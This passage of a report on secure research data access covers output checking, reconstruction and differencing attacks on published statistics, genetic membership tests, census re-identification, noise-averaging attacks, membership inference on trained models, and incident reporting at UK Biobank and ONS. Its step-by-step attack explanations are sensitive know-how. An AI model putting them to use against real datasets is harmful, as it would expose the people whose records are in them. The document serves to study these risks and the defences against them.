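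ONS used £46,760 from DARE UK to run a longer trial, which aimed to compare the tool with manual checks. DARE UK's *SOAR making research output checking faster and safer* reports that in the first few months ONS staff got the Python version working but had compatibility problems with the statistical packages Stata and R. DARE UK announced the final reports from this and five other trials in 2026. The announcement focused on general lessons, such as the need for funding and better coordination, and did not include an error rate for the tool.

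The software may be worth using even without a proven gain in accuracy. It warns researchers before they submit an unsafe table, and it lets checkers spend more time on difficult cases. DARE UK (2024) emphasised both benefits in its slides on the project. However, a checker who sees no highlighted cells may assume there is no problem to find.

### The cost of checking everything

The clearest sign that manual checks are hard to scale is UK Biobank's estimate that they would need more than 80 full-time staff. UK Biobank had nearly 29,000 researchers, about 15 times the number actively using the ONS service.

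UK Biobank's estimate is higher than OpenSAFELY's review times would suggest. If 80 people each spent 1,500 hours a year on checks, and two of them spent 15 minutes each on every request, they could handle 240,000 requests a year, or more than eight per researcher. The typical OpenSAFELY project had made two in total. UK Biobank may have expected more requests, or larger and more complicated files, since many of its users work on genetics. It did not publish its calculation, so outsiders cannot tell whether a smaller team would be enough.

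Green and colleagues recommend two less expensive ways to reduce the checking work: training researchers to request only what they need, and letting members of the same project discuss results by sharing their screens. They consider it unreasonable to worry that a colleague might identify someone from a shared screen, because the data are usually de-identified and the colleague cannot search them. This argument is mostly persuasive, but a colleague who already knows a patient might be able to identify them from a single row.

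UK Biobank chose to automate its checks, with a planned system made up of an airlock and an AI "decision engine" that assesses the files. It expects this to be more consistent than manual checks. It calls the system "first-in-class", which means no similar system has a record to judge it by. Small error rates would matter at this scale. If researchers submitted 240,000 files a year, one in 1,000 contained participants' records and the system caught 95% of those, 12 files containing records would still get out each year.

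## Recovering records from published statistics and trained models

Output checkers mostly judge one result at a time, but subtracting one approved result from another can expose a person, which is called differencing. With enough results, similar arithmetic can rebuild much of a dataset, which is called a reconstruction attack.

### A table solved by elimination

Suppose each of a clinic's five staff works three days a week. For each day, a researcher publishes how many of the staff on duty have had tuberculosis. The staff rota is public.

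| Day | On duty | Have had tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Ann, Ben, Cara | 1 |
| Tuesday | Ben, Cara, Dev | 2 |
| Wednesday | Cara, Dev, Eve | 1 |
| Thursday | Dev, Eve, Ann | 1 |
| Friday | Eve, Ann, Ben | 1 |

No single row reveals who has had the disease, and there are initially 32 possible combinations. The counts add up to 6, and everyone appears three times, so two people have had it. Both were on duty on Tuesday, which rules out Ann and Eve. Friday's case must then be Ben, and Thursday's must be Dev.

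A minimum count of ten would have blocked this table. But a computer can also recover records from thousands of larger counts, because each count rules out some of the remaining combinations.

### Dinur and Nissim's theorem

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that an attacker can recover records from published statistics even if each one is slightly wrong. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the proof using a dataset of *n* people, each with one secret that is either yes or no. The attacker already knows everything else about them. She asks how many people in various groups have a "yes", and each answer may be off by as much as *E*.

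If she asks about every possible group, she can recover all but 4*E* of the secrets. With 1,000 people and answers that are off by up to 50, she gets at least 800 right.

To do this, she picks any list of secrets that fits all the answers. Suppose her list wrongly gives a "no" to more than 2*E* people. She asked how many of exactly those people have a "yes". The true count is more than 2*E*, but her list implies zero, and no published answer can be within *E* of both, so she would have rejected the list. By the same argument, her list wrongly gives a "yes" to at most 2*E* people, so it contains at most 4*E* errors in total.

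This attack is impractical because the number of groups is 2ⁿ, which is more than a billion for 30 people. Dinur and Nissim's other attack needs only a number of random questions proportional to *n*, and ordinary optimisation software can solve it, but the errors in the answers must be well below the square root of *n*. If no answer is off by more than *E*, the number of secrets the attacker gets wrong is at most a constant times *E*². For 10,000 people the square root is 100, so if no answer is off by more than 10, she gets all but a few hundred right, depending on the constant.

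The attacker doesn't have to ask about anyone by name, because people's other characteristics distinguish them. The questions don't have to be truly random either, since counts of people with particular combinations of characteristics, such as blue eyes, brown hair and an August birthday, can be enough. Some simpler statistics, such as histograms, are much harder to exploit.

Preventing reconstruction also doesn't guarantee privacy. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agency could calculate its statistics from a random half of the records. Nobody could then recover three-quarters of the secrets, but the statistics might still expose everyone in the half it used.

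### Finding one person in pooled genetic data

Sometimes the secret is whether a person is in the dataset. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed how to find this out from DNA in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*. They were mainly interested in forensics, where investigators may want to know whether a mixture of traces from many people includes a suspect's DNA.

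The method uses hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome where people commonly differ. At each position, a person has zero, one or two copies of a given variant, which corresponds to a frequency of 0%, 50% or 100%. The method compares her frequency, *Y*, with the frequency in the mixture, *M*, and in a reference population of similar ancestry, *P*:

*D* = |*Y* − *P*| − |*Y* − *M*|

A positive *D* means she is closer to the mixture than to the reference population. Suppose half of all copies in the population carry the variant and she has two. Adding her to a pool of 100 people moves its expected frequency from 50% to 50.5%. At one position, this shift doesn't show whether she is in the pool, because the choice of the other 99 people typically moves the frequency by several times as much. Over hundreds of thousands of positions, these chance differences largely cancel out, while her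 small effect adds up.

Homer and colleagues made eight mixtures of DNA from known people and tested who was in them. In the six mixtures of more than 40 people, they identified everyone with no false positives, even where each person contributed only about 0.2% of the DNA. The results were just as clear with 50,000 DNA positions as with about 500,000. The method could also detect people through their parents' DNA, so someone could be exposed without having had a genetic test.

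This laboratory test used physical mixtures, not published data. But many genetic studies published the frequency of each variant among their participants, partly to avoid releasing individual records. Homer and colleagues concluded that these frequencies did not hide who had taken part. Published frequencies should be easier to attack than physical mixtures because they contain less measurement noise.

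The US National Institutes of Health removed such statistics from the public parts of its databases on 25 August 2008, four days before the paper came out. The Wellcome Trust's case-control consortium and the Broad Institute did the same with theirs. According to NIH (2008), an attacker would need to already have data on at least 10,000 positions in the person's genome. The attacker would learn only that the person was in a particular group, but if everyone in the group had a disease, that would reveal a diagnosis.

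According to the Los Angeles Times' *DNA profiles blocked from public access*, 140 people or institutions had downloaded some of the data between January and the withdrawal, and nobody could get those copies back.

NIH reopened access to most of these statistics in November 2018. In *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (2018), Eric Green, who directed NIH's genome institute, wrote that NIH knew of no reported case of anyone using them to identify a participant, apart from research meant to show that it was possible. He also noted that journals and other databases had kept publishing similar results throughout those ten years. Extra protection remained available for studies of isolated populations or stigmatised traits.

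The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because someone could test a neighbour's DNA against a downloaded file without leaving a trace. They would also need a detailed genetic profile of the neighbour, which was probably a stronger barrier in 2008, when NIH said that few people outside research used the necessary technology. NIH had published the statistics at risk itself; they were not results that checkers had released from a secure environment.

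### The US Census Bureau attacks its own tables

The largest demonstration used the 2010 US census. The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from it, many for single blocks, some of which had only one resident. Before making the tables, the bureau swapped some households' records between places. It regarded the swapped records as confidential and would release only a 10% sample of them, which identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people. Tables made from the same records could go down to the block because the bureau assumed that combining people's records into totals protected them.

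Abowd, Adams and colleagues, many of whom worked or had worked for the bureau, tested that assumption in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023). They used 34 of the 180 sets of tables, treated each published count as an equation, and had software find a set of individual records that satisfied all the equations.

A reader can recover the record of the only resident of a block in Yankton, South Dakota, without software. One table gives his race, another gives his sex and age group, and a third shows that he is not Hispanic. Only one set of records fits the tables for a block of 16 people in Alabama, too.

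The software could also check whether any other set of records would fit a block's tables. It found no alternative for 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. An attacker could confirm this from public data alone. Extra tables rule out more alternatives. Without two of the 34 sets of tables, the blocks with only one possible set of records would have been home to 83 million people.

This certainty applies only to age groups, which are exact years up to age 21 and broader ranges above that, and to the records after swapping. A reconstructed record has no name attached, and because of swapping it might match the bureau's file perfectly but describe someone from another block.

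Abowd and colleagues therefore tried to match names to the records and checked the results against people's real census answers. They linked the records to two lists of names, addresses, sexes and ages. One list combined commercial databases bought around 2010. The other came from the census itself, to imitate an attacker with very good information. They compared the results with guessing that everyone had the most common race and ethnicity on their block.

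| Source of the names | Correct matches using reconstructed records | Correct matches using the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial databases | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| The census itself | 77.9% | 76.6% |

By this measure, the elaborate attack did only slightly better than the guess when the names came from the census itself, and worse when they came from commercial data.

### The argument over guessing

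Critics had already made this point about an earlier version of the experiment, in which 46.48% of the reconstructed records matched someone on the same block by exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, calculated how many records would match by chance. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with random people and found that a random combination of age and sex appeared on a block 52.6% of the time. Guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity would be right 77.8% of the time. Multiplying the two gives 40.9%, not far below the bureau's 46.48%.

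*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* repeats the argument with real 2010 census data instead of simulated blocks. It describes its method as ordinary statistical inference, which census data are meant to support.

Abowd and colleagues reply that Ruggles and Van Riper let several guesses match the same real person, which inflates the score. More importantly, they argue that an average can't show who is at risk. Suppose nine people on a block are White and one is Asian. Guessing "White" for everyone is right 90% of the time but always wrong about the Asian resident. If published tables reveal her race, they do so because her own answer went into them.

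They therefore looked at people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one on their block, and whose combination of sex and age group was unique there. There were 3.4 million such people in the blocks with only one solution, and the attack inferred their race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy. Guessing the most common race and ethnicity on the block is always wrong for this group by definition, so comparing the attack with that guess makes the attack look better than it should. Still, 95% is impressive when there are more than a hundred possible combinations of race and ethnicity, and the critics' averages don't explain it.

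The accuracy of the attacker's list also matters. Only 37% of the records in the commercial databases agreed with the census on a person's block, sex and age group. An attacker with the wrong address for someone may attach a perfectly reconstructed record to the wrong person.

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the published tables, so no particular one can be trusted. The objection doesn't apply to the 97 million people whose blocks have only one solution, as found in the later check for alternative solutions. It still has some force for everyone else, although Abowd and colleagues calculate that at most 20.1% of all the records could be wrong, and only in race or ethnicity.

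Ruggles and Van Riper also argued that an intruder could not tell which records were right. *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* describes a different attack that ranks reconstructed records by how likely they are to be real. The attack did much better than methods that used only information about the general population, so some of its success came from the published statistics.

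An attacker may have little reason to reconstruct census records. Ruggles and Van Riper note that people can often find an individual's age, race or home ownership in voter lists and property records. Abowd and colleagues respond that other census tables could reveal whether a child is adopted, whether a couple is in a same-sex marriage or whether a household has more people than its lease allows. This risk is plausible, but they did not reconstruct those details.

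In the experiment, an agency tested its own publications. There may also have been real attacks. A blogger who writes as Ted calls it an "open secret" that political operatives reconstructed census records to help them draw electoral districts, and says some demographers admitted the practice was common. Ted names no one and gives no example, so the claim needs investigation before it can be treated as established.

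### From added noise to a ban on it

The experiment led the Census Bureau to protect the 2020 census with differential privacy. This method adds enough random noise to statistics that including or leaving out any one person barely changes the chance of any given result. The mathematical guarantee holds regardless of what else an attacker knows. The noise also makes the statistics less accurate, especially for small places.

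The US government reversed course on 4 June 2026, when the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) barred the Census Bureau from adding noise to any new statistical product. The bureau must instead publish less detail, for example by using wider age groups, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers synthetic data and record swapping, the method the bureau used in 2010.

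The bureau can stop reconstruction by removing enough detail from what it publishes, because fewer counts give an attacker fewer equations to work with. Abowd and colleagues concluded that the alternatives they tested, withholding figures and stronger swapping, would either fail to protect people or make the data too poor for drawing electoral districts. The bureau accepts that small areas and small groups are likely to lose the most detail. It plans to publish a trial version of its 2030 tables in mid-2027, and outsiders could try to reconstruct records from it.

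The order does not apply to researchers who write up results from the government's research data centres. They may still use noise if they state that the views are their own.

### Averaging away the noise in Australia

Adding noise gives little protection if an attacker can ask the same question in enough different ways. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' online service TableBuilder lets people make their own tables from census records. It adds a small random number to each count and shows very small counts as zero. If two questions cover exactly the same people, it adds the same random number to both, so repeating a question does not help an attacker find the true count.

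*Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (Asghar and Kaafar, 2019) describes a way around this. Suppose an attacker wants to know how many men live in a suburb, and the true answer is 100. She could ask how many were born in Australia and how many were born elsewhere, and get 71 and 28, for a total of 99. She could then ask how many have jobs and how many don't, and get 62 and 41, for a total of 103. Each question covers a different group, so each answer contains new noise, but the true total is always 100. As she averages more of these totals, the result approaches 100.

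If the noise is a whole number from −2 to 2, each equally likely, the total of two answers is typically off by about 2. Averaging 200 such totals reduces the typical error to about 0.14, so rounding to the nearest whole number almost always gives the true count. She would have enough questions, because a characteristic with only nine categories gives her 255 ways to split the men into two groups.

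She can then recover the counts that TableBuilder hides. If only one of the 100 men is in his thirties, TableBuilder reports zero. But she can find the exact total, 100, and the exact number who are not in their thirties, 99, and subtract.

Asghar and Kaafar recovered the count for each of more than 107 values of one characteristic, using 400 questions per value. They could also work out how much noise the system added. For noise of up to 5 in either direction, 200 questions were enough over 95% of the time.

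Asghar and Kaafar tested the attack on invented records, using the same kind of algorithm as TableBuilder. They did not attack the live service, partly for ethical reasons. That would have required a script to send more than 40,000 questions through the website, which would be easy to notice if anyone were watching. The agency also uses TableBuilder to publish its own data. One version was open to guests without registration, so its users had not been through anything like the vetting at ONS.

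Asghar and Kaafar's preferred remedy is to add more noise as the number of questions grows, but this makes the service less useful to someone with many legitimate questions. Commercial products have had similar problems. Researchers successfully attacked Diffix, a system designed to answer statistical questions without revealing the underlying records.

### Why secure environments release too little for most of these attacks

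The census reconstruction used about 5 billion independent statistics on 309 million people, or roughly 16 per person. Research projects release far fewer. The typical OpenSAFELY project made two requests of about five files each. Even if every file contained 1,000 numbers, the project would have released only 10,000 numbers from a dataset that might cover millions of people, too few for anyone to reconstruct most of it.

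Small groups within the dataset are less safe. Ten thousand numbers could be more than enough to reconstruct the records of 200 patients with a rare disease, especially if several teams have studied those patients. Output checkers would need to track the total released about such groups over the life of the dataset, but they usually see only the current request. Genetic results are another exception, because a single file from one study can contain frequencies for a million positions.

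The demonstrations show that the recovery methods work on real data or realistic copies of it. None used results that had passed an output check in a secure environment, so they give no estimate of how often such results can be combined to expose someone.

### Trained models as outputs

A trained model can contain far more numbers than a table. A regression might have 14 coefficients, each with a clear meaning, but a neural network can have millions of weights. A checker cannot tell what any weight reveals by looking at it, and she cannot apply a minimum count of ten to it as she would to a cell in a table.

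A model trained on confidential records can reveal information about them in two ways after it leaves the secure system. In membership inference, an attacker who already has someone's record works out whether the model was trained on it. In memorisation, the model has stored details of its training records, which an attacker may be able to extract without having seen them before.

Membership inference works because models tend to perform better on records they were trained on. Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict which patients will be readmitted. An attacker who knows whether her colleague was readmitted enters his details and checks what probability the model gives to that outcome. She then trains similar models on other patients and checks what probability they give to it. If the hospital's model gives a much higher probability than hers do, his record was probably in its training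 data. Homer's test uses the same logic, with a reference population in place of the attacker's own models.

The significance of learning that someone's record was in the training data depends on who else is in the data. Membership reveals a diagnosis if the model was trained only on patients at an HIV clinic, but almost nothing if it was trained on a register of the entire population.

Average success rates can be as misleading here as in the census dispute. Suppose 10,000 people in a region of one million are in the training data, and an attack correctly flags 80% of them but also wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. It will flag 8,000 people who are in the data and 198,000 who are not, so only about 4% of its flags are correct. A more selective attack might flag 1% of the people in the data and one in 100,000 of the others, which gives 100 correct flags and about 10 false ones. The second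 attack looks nearly useless on average, but about 91% of the people it flags are in the data, and they will often be people with unusual records.

Some models memorise training data by design. A nearest-neighbour model predicts by looking up the most similar past patients, so it has to contain their records, and releasing it would amount to releasing microdata. A support vector machine may also keep some of its training records. A decision tree doesn't store whole records, but one of its branches might apply only to women over 90 with a particular rare disease, and the training data might include only one such patient.

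Memorisation in neural networks is usually accidental. A language model trained on doctors' notes might learn an unusual note so closely that it can complete the note from its opening words. Removing names before training would limit the damage but not prevent it, because the rest of the note could identify the patient. Memorisation can also be difficult to distinguish from ordinary learning. If a model correctly predicts that a patient with diabetes takes metformin, it has learned something about diabetes, but if it correctly predicts the date of her car accident, it has probably memorised her record.

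### Whether a model may leave

ONS bans taking model files out of its secure system. The ban is easy to enforce, and it spares checkers from having to judge whether a model is safe to release, which would be very hard. It also prevents a hospital from using a model built in the system, even if the model is harmless.

Checkers must still use some judgement under the ban, because researchers can write small models as tables or code, which ONS does release. A table of regression coefficients is a complete model, and a decision tree can be written as a few dozen lines of code. The ordinary rules work reasonably well for these simple models. For a decision tree, the checker needs to know how many people are behind each branch and can require at least ten.

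An operator that wanted to release larger models would have to decide case by case. It could refuse types that store records, such as nearest-neighbour models. It could test other types before release by attacking them with records from the training data and similar records that were not used, paying most attention to the patients who are easiest to detect. Passing would not prove that a model is safe, because the test would cover only known attacks. Training the model with differential privacy would give a stronger guarantee, but would usually make it less accurate, often especially for rare groups. The operator could also keep the model inside the secure system and let outsiders query it, though the answers might still reveal whether a person's record was in the training data.

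UK Biobank's Oversight Committee similarly wants the planned study of re-identification to consider differential privacy, less detailed data and homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data.

Tests of this kind assume that the researcher is honest. A dishonest one could hide records in a model file. The 6.5-megabyte table of 500,000 diagnoses would take up less than a fifth of a network with ten million weights, at four bytes each. A membership test on the network might find nothing wrong, because the hidden records would have little effect on the network's predictions.

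A release also cannot be undone, and attacks improve over time. NIH's pooled genetic data had been public for about seven months when the agency learned of Homer's method, and by then 140 copies were out of its control. An operator that releases a model has to consider both the attacks it can run today and those that someone may invent while copies are still in circulation.

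## How incidents are found and how few are published

Outsiders learn about failures in secure data access only from incidents that someone noticed, recorded and made public. An incident can fail to reach the public at any of these stages, even if everyone who deals with it follows the rules.

### From a phone photo to the public record

Suppose a researcher using OpenSAFELY, the platform for analysing NHS records, photographs a table that nobody has checked yet and sends the picture to a friend at another university for advice. She has broken the rules, because OpenSAFELY's *Incident Management Policy* gives taking pictures of results as an example of an incident.

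At first only she and her friend know about the incident. The platform can log her session but not what she does with her phone, so if neither of them tells anyone, the incident never enters any record.

Suppose a colleague on her project sees the picture. He must email OpenSAFELY's incident team immediately, and the whole project team must stop work on the platform until the incident team lets them resume. The pause is meant to contain the damage rather than punish anyone, but it gives him a reason not to report what he saw. Statistics Denmark's suspensions create a similar incentive.

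If he reports it anyway, the incident team informs NHS England, which is legally responsible for the data. NHS England's data protection officer then assesses the risk to patients. If the table contained only large counts, the officer may well decide that nobody is at risk, in which case NHS England doesn't have to tell the patients or the ICO, which is the data protection regulator.

The policy does not provide for telling the wider public about incidents. To limit further risk, it forbids people to discuss an incident with anyone except the staff managing it. Outsiders will therefore not hear that the researcher broke a rule, even though her colleague reported it and the staff handled it properly.

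The number of incidents an operator reports also depends on what it counts as an incident. OpenSAFELY includes near misses, meaning events that could have caused a breach but did not. An operator that counts only escaped data would report fewer incidents, even if its system were no safer, and might ignore useful warnings. According to medConfidential's *The consolidated list of unanswered questions for UK Biobank* (2026), some users had written to UK Biobank by April 2025 that "a nefarious user could trivially export data" from its platform. They wrote a year before the sale listings came to light, and a count of escaped files would have left their letter out.

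### What monitoring missed at UK Biobank

UK Biobank was already paying a company to monitor the internet, including the dark web, and had other controls meant to find participants' records in public places. None of these found the listings on Xianyu. In UK Biobank's June report, the Oversight Committee's independent risk expert concluded that UK Biobank might not have known about the sale without the anonymous email.

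The expert acknowledged that it is hard to build a system that finds such exposures reliably. The expert advised UK Biobank to review what its current system can do and to set clear expectations for the suppliers it depends on.

Once staff knew where to look, they found the other two listings within three days. They also saw sellers mention other health studies, including FinnGen in Finland and All of Us in the United States, and warned those studies. The hard part had been knowing which website to search and in which language. UK Biobank had to ask colleagues at the China Kadoorie Biobank, another health study, for help with the Chinese text.

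An annex to the report describes the monitoring of downloads from the platform itself as "after the event", so it came too late to stop a file from leaving. UK Biobank says that alerts from this monitoring led it to improve security, for example by introducing multi-factor authentication. The company that runs the platform has therefore presumably spotted other suspicious activity, but the report does not describe or count those cases.

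### Logs, audits and people who speak up

Logs are the best source on what happened inside a system, if the operator keeps them and someone reads them. ONS's *FOI reference* (2026), a reply to a freedom of information request, states that ONS could not say how many malicious emails it had blocked since 2022 because it keeps that information for only 30 days. That is reasonable for blocked emails, but an operator that deleted its download logs as quickly could not investigate a theft discovered a year later.

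Audits are better at finding weak controls than at finding individual incidents. Under the UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act 2017 Processor Accreditation Guidance* (2024), every accredited environment has a security review each year. The reviewers arrange the date about six weeks ahead, and the operator sends them its own summary of changes two weeks before the review. The reviewers look at different controls each year and cover every area at least once in five years. A review like this might well discover that an operator has stopped removing former researchers' accounts, but it is unlikely to discover a photograph on a researcher's phone.

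People close to an incident can notice things that neither software nor auditors would. Both of the people who emailed UK Biobank in April were apparently researchers in China, and they recognised that the offers were illegitimate. A data holder can't schedule tip-offs, but it can make them more likely. Publicity about the first case prompted the second email, which was about the training company MUMDATA.

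Journalists and campaigners can search widely, but mostly in public places. According to medConfidential, outsiders know about a case at Yale University only because students on a 2024 course posted their work on GitHub. Outsiders could not have found the work if the students had kept it on their laptops. A minister told the House of Commons that Yale had broken UK Biobank's rules, and Collins named the university on the BBC. medConfidential complains that the Oversight Committee did not examine the case.

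Data holders also rely on researchers to report themselves, and some offer leniency in return. Under the UK Data Service's *Licence compliance policy* (2026), a researcher who promptly reports and corrects an accidental breach may receive a lighter penalty, while deliberate breaches discovered by someone else bring harsher ones. Researchers who use ONS data in the service's Secure Lab have an even stronger reason to report accidental disclosures. ONS has said it will always seek prosecution for breaches of the Statistics and Registration Service Act, which carry up to two years in prison, unless the disclosure was accidental and self-reported or there is a clear legal defence.

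This should encourage people to report honest mistakes, but it gives someone who took data on purpose no reason to report it. The threat may also be weak, since Desai and colleagues knew of no statistical institute that had ever brought such a case against a researcher.

### Who has to be told

UK data protection law requires the organisation in charge of the data to notify the ICO of some breaches within 72 hours. According to OpenSAFELY, the duty applies when a breach of personal data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. An organisation that handles data for another, as the University of Oxford does for NHS England, must tell that organisation about a breach without undue delay. Like NIH's 24-hour limit, the 72 hours start only when the organisation in charge becomes aware of the breach.

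UK Biobank met the deadline after the April tip-off and also reported the incident to the Charity Commission, its research ethics committee, the Human Tissue Authority and the bodies that supply its health records in England, Scotland and Wales.

It is less clear whether UK Biobank reported the earlier leaks. In March 2026 medConfidential asked whether UK Biobank had told the ICO about the health records on GitHub, which included the reasons for participants' hospital visits. The question is fair because the sale listings that UK Biobank did report offered the same kind of de-identified records. If UK Biobank did not report the GitHub files, it would need to explain why records that anyone could download for free posed less risk than records advertised for sale.

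Data about companies are another gap in reporting. According to the UK Data Service, the Statistics and Registration Service Act protects information about companies as well as people, so it may be a crime for a researcher to leak one brewery's sales figures from an ONS business survey. But data protection law covers only people, so ONS would have no duty under it to tell the ICO about the leak.

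The UK Statistics Authority could fill that gap, because it accredits secure environments under the Digital Economy Act. Its scheme has accredited 12 environments, more than 6,400 researchers and nearly 1,300 projects, according to the Authority's *Digital Economy Act 2017* (2026). The Authority's *Research Code of Practice and Accreditation Criteria* (2018) requires operators to have a plan for major incidents and a policy on breaches of confidentiality, but does not explicitly require them to report each breach to the Authority.

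The 2018 criteria may discourage reports, because a "reported or suspected data breach" is enough for the Authority to suspend or withdraw an operator's accreditation. An operator therefore puts its whole service at risk by reporting a suspicion that might otherwise never come to light. In practice the Authority probably uses its discretion, since its 2024 guidance provides for a review when someone reports a significant incident, but a manager could not be sure of that from the criteria.

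In July 2026 the Authority proposed changing both rules. The UK Statistics Authority's *Accreditation criteria* (2026) would require operators to report actual and suspected security breaches without undue delay, whether the data concerned people or companies. Operators would also have to disclose relevant past incidents, including ones that led to no action by a regulator. A suspected breach would no longer be a listed reason for withdrawing an operator's accreditation. A research project could still lose its accreditation over an actual breach, but not over a suspected one.

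These changes work well together because they create a duty to report and remove a penalty for reporting, but they are still proposals. The Authority's consultation was due to close on 23 October, although the Royal Statistical Society's *Upcoming policy consultations* gives a closing date of 31 December 2027. The draft also doesn't require anyone to publish the number of breaches.

In the United States, the duty to report a breach depends on who holds the data. NIH's 24-hour limit applies to developers who work with its genetic data. Separately, HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires hospitals and health insurers to report breaches of patients' records to the government, which publishes a list of breaches affecting 500 or more people. HIPAA's requirement does not cover properly de-identified research records, so a leak of such records need not appear on the list.

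### What outsiders can see

Many operators publish their procedures for handling incidents, but few publish the incidents they have had. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, runs its own TRE and has put its *Data incidents* procedure online. Under this procedure, staff call a meeting as soon as possible, decide whether to suspend a user or refer the case to the ICO, and write a report for those invited to the meeting. The invitees include representatives of the research project, who share in the decision. These representatives probably know the most about what went wrong, but they may also have the most to lose.

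The table compares the main public documents on incidents in secure environments and licensed downloads.

| Organisation | What outsiders can read | Does it list or count incidents? |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | Violations at dbGaP up to July 2018, with the action taken | Yes |
| Stats NZ | A table of breaches of its IDI policies, released on request in 2018 | Yes |
| UK Biobank | A report on the 2026 sale listings that names the hospitals involved | Only for the listings and MUMDATA |
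| Statistics Denmark | Penalties for each kind of breach | No |
| UK Data Service | Penalties, with examples of breaches | No |
| OpenSAFELY | Its procedure for reporting incidents | No |
| Alan Turing Institute | Its procedure for investigating incidents | No |

NIH stands out because it chose to publish a list. Stats NZ produced its table only after Beagle asked for one.

It is less clear whether ONS publishes its incidents. Its page about the Secure Research Service gives two figures every quarter, the number of current projects and the number that started in the past year (254 in July 2026). Neither concerns incidents. In its policy on research access, ONS promises to publish how it will investigate breaches, so that researchers and the public can understand the process. That would not show whether any breaches had occurred.

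In response to the freedom of information request mentioned earlier, ONS refused to say how many times a malicious actor had gained access to its systems in each year from 2022 to 2025, or what share of staff had failed tests with fake phishing emails. It reported no ransomware attempts. It also reported a total of two attempts to knock its websites offline, but its yearly figures of one in 2024 and two in 2025 add up to three.

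The refusal covers all of ONS, not just its research service, and it isn't evidence that anyone broke in. An organisation has reason to refuse even when the number is zero, because refusing only when it was above zero would reveal that it was. ONS argued that the figures could help attackers. That argument would be much weaker against a request like Beagle's, which concerned rule-breaking by approved users.

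The UK Statistics Authority knows more than it makes public. Its reviewers summarise each annual review in a short report for the Research Accreditation Panel, which can impose sanctions. An organisation that supplies data can ask to see an environment's assessment, but to see the evidence behind it, the organisation needs the panel's permission and has to attend a presentation in person. The public gets a register of accredited organisations and grades such as "capable" or "mature". Under the 2018 criteria, the Authority may also share details of suspended researchers with other accredited environments. This helps to keep those researchers from moving to another system, but it doesn't tell the public how many have been suspended.

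GitHub publishes the copyright notices it receives, which allowed Rocher to build a tracker of UK Biobank's notices. The tracker is one of the most useful public records of UK Biobank's leaks. If the same files had appeared on a website that keeps such notices private, outsiders would have had no notices to count.

Lists of who received which data can also help outsiders recognise an incident. NHS England began publishing such registers after 2014, according to medConfidential. UK Biobank publishes a list of projects, but medConfidential objects that it doesn't show which data each one received. medConfidential also says that UK Biobank listed no new projects from July 2024 until about mid-2025. During that period, someone who found a hospital file on a website could not have used the list to check whether a newly approved project was entitled to it.

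### The claim of more than 500 exposures

The number of times UK Biobank's data have appeared online is in dispute. After the Oversight Committee published its report, medConfidential claimed to know of hundreds of instances, and wrote that there were also "500+ that Biobank admits only privately". It mentioned a private briefing but did not publish or quote it.

The claim is plausible, because the 110 notices on Rocher's tracker in April leave out files that researchers removed when UK Biobank contacted them. If most researchers remove files after an email, the total could well be several hundred.

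medConfidential is very critical of UK Biobank, and it doesn't define an "instance". If one researcher uploads 20 files and a student copies all of them, that could count as one instance (the mistake), two (the repositories) or 40 (the files). It is also unclear whether the 500 instances overlap with the hundreds that medConfidential already knew about. The figure should therefore be treated as a claim until someone publishes the evidence for it.

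The Oversight Committee's report describes how researchers leave data on GitHub and similar sites, and says that UK Biobank actively pursues the problem, but it does not give the number of cases. UK Biobank could resolve the uncertainty by publishing its own total.

### Whether operators should publish more

There are good reasons to keep an incident secret at first. If UK Biobank had announced the listings on the day of the tip-off, the sellers might have moved to another site before staff could pose as a buyer and trace the data. Early accounts can also be wrong. The independent expert noted that UK Biobank had to revise some of its first assessments repeatedly, including ones it had used to brief the government. These reasons support a delay of days or weeks, but they are much weaker once an investigation is over.

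ONS's argument about attackers can stay valid for longer. ONS warned that a successful attack could cause emotional and financial distress and a loss of public trust, and concluded that preventing crime outweighed transparency. This is persuasive for the phishing test results, because an attacker who learned that a third of staff clicked on fake links would know to try phishing. It is less persuasive for the number of past intrusions, because a total for 2022 doesn't show how anyone got in or whether the same method would still work.

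Publicity could also make researchers less willing to report their own breaches. A doctoral student might tell her supervisor and the data service that she had taken a screenshot, but not if she expected to see her name in a newspaper. Leaving out names would help, though perhaps not enough in a small environment. If one with 15 users reported a single breach in a year, colleagues could probably guess who was responsible. Output checkers would not release a count of one about patients, and breach counts could be treated the same way. The Authority could avoid the problem by publishing a combined total for all 12 accredited environments.

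Operators may also fear that the public would misread the numbers. An environment that encourages people to report near misses will record more incidents than one where nobody looks for them, and a newspaper might therefore call it less safe. This risk is real, but operators can reduce it by publishing what they count as an incident and how they found each one.

The main argument for publication is that volunteers, patients and the organisations that supply data can't judge a risk they don't know about. A volunteer deciding whether to stay in UK Biobank might reasonably want to know whether her records had been online once or hundreds of times. Operators would benefit too, because they could learn from one another's mistakes and publicity can prompt more tip-offs, as the MUMDATA email shows.

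Evidence from UK Biobank suggests that how people learn of an incident strongly affects their trust, which bears on the concern that publishing incidents will destroy it. UK Biobank found that the timing of its messages influenced participants' dissatisfaction more than anything else it examined. People who first heard about the incident from the media suffered what the report calls a "trust shock", and the tone of their responses improved once UK Biobank wrote to them directly. This is UK Biobank's own reading of its correspondence, and people who get in touch may not be typical. The finding still fits medConfidential's view that the public forgives honest mistakes that get corrected, but not "deliberate word games".

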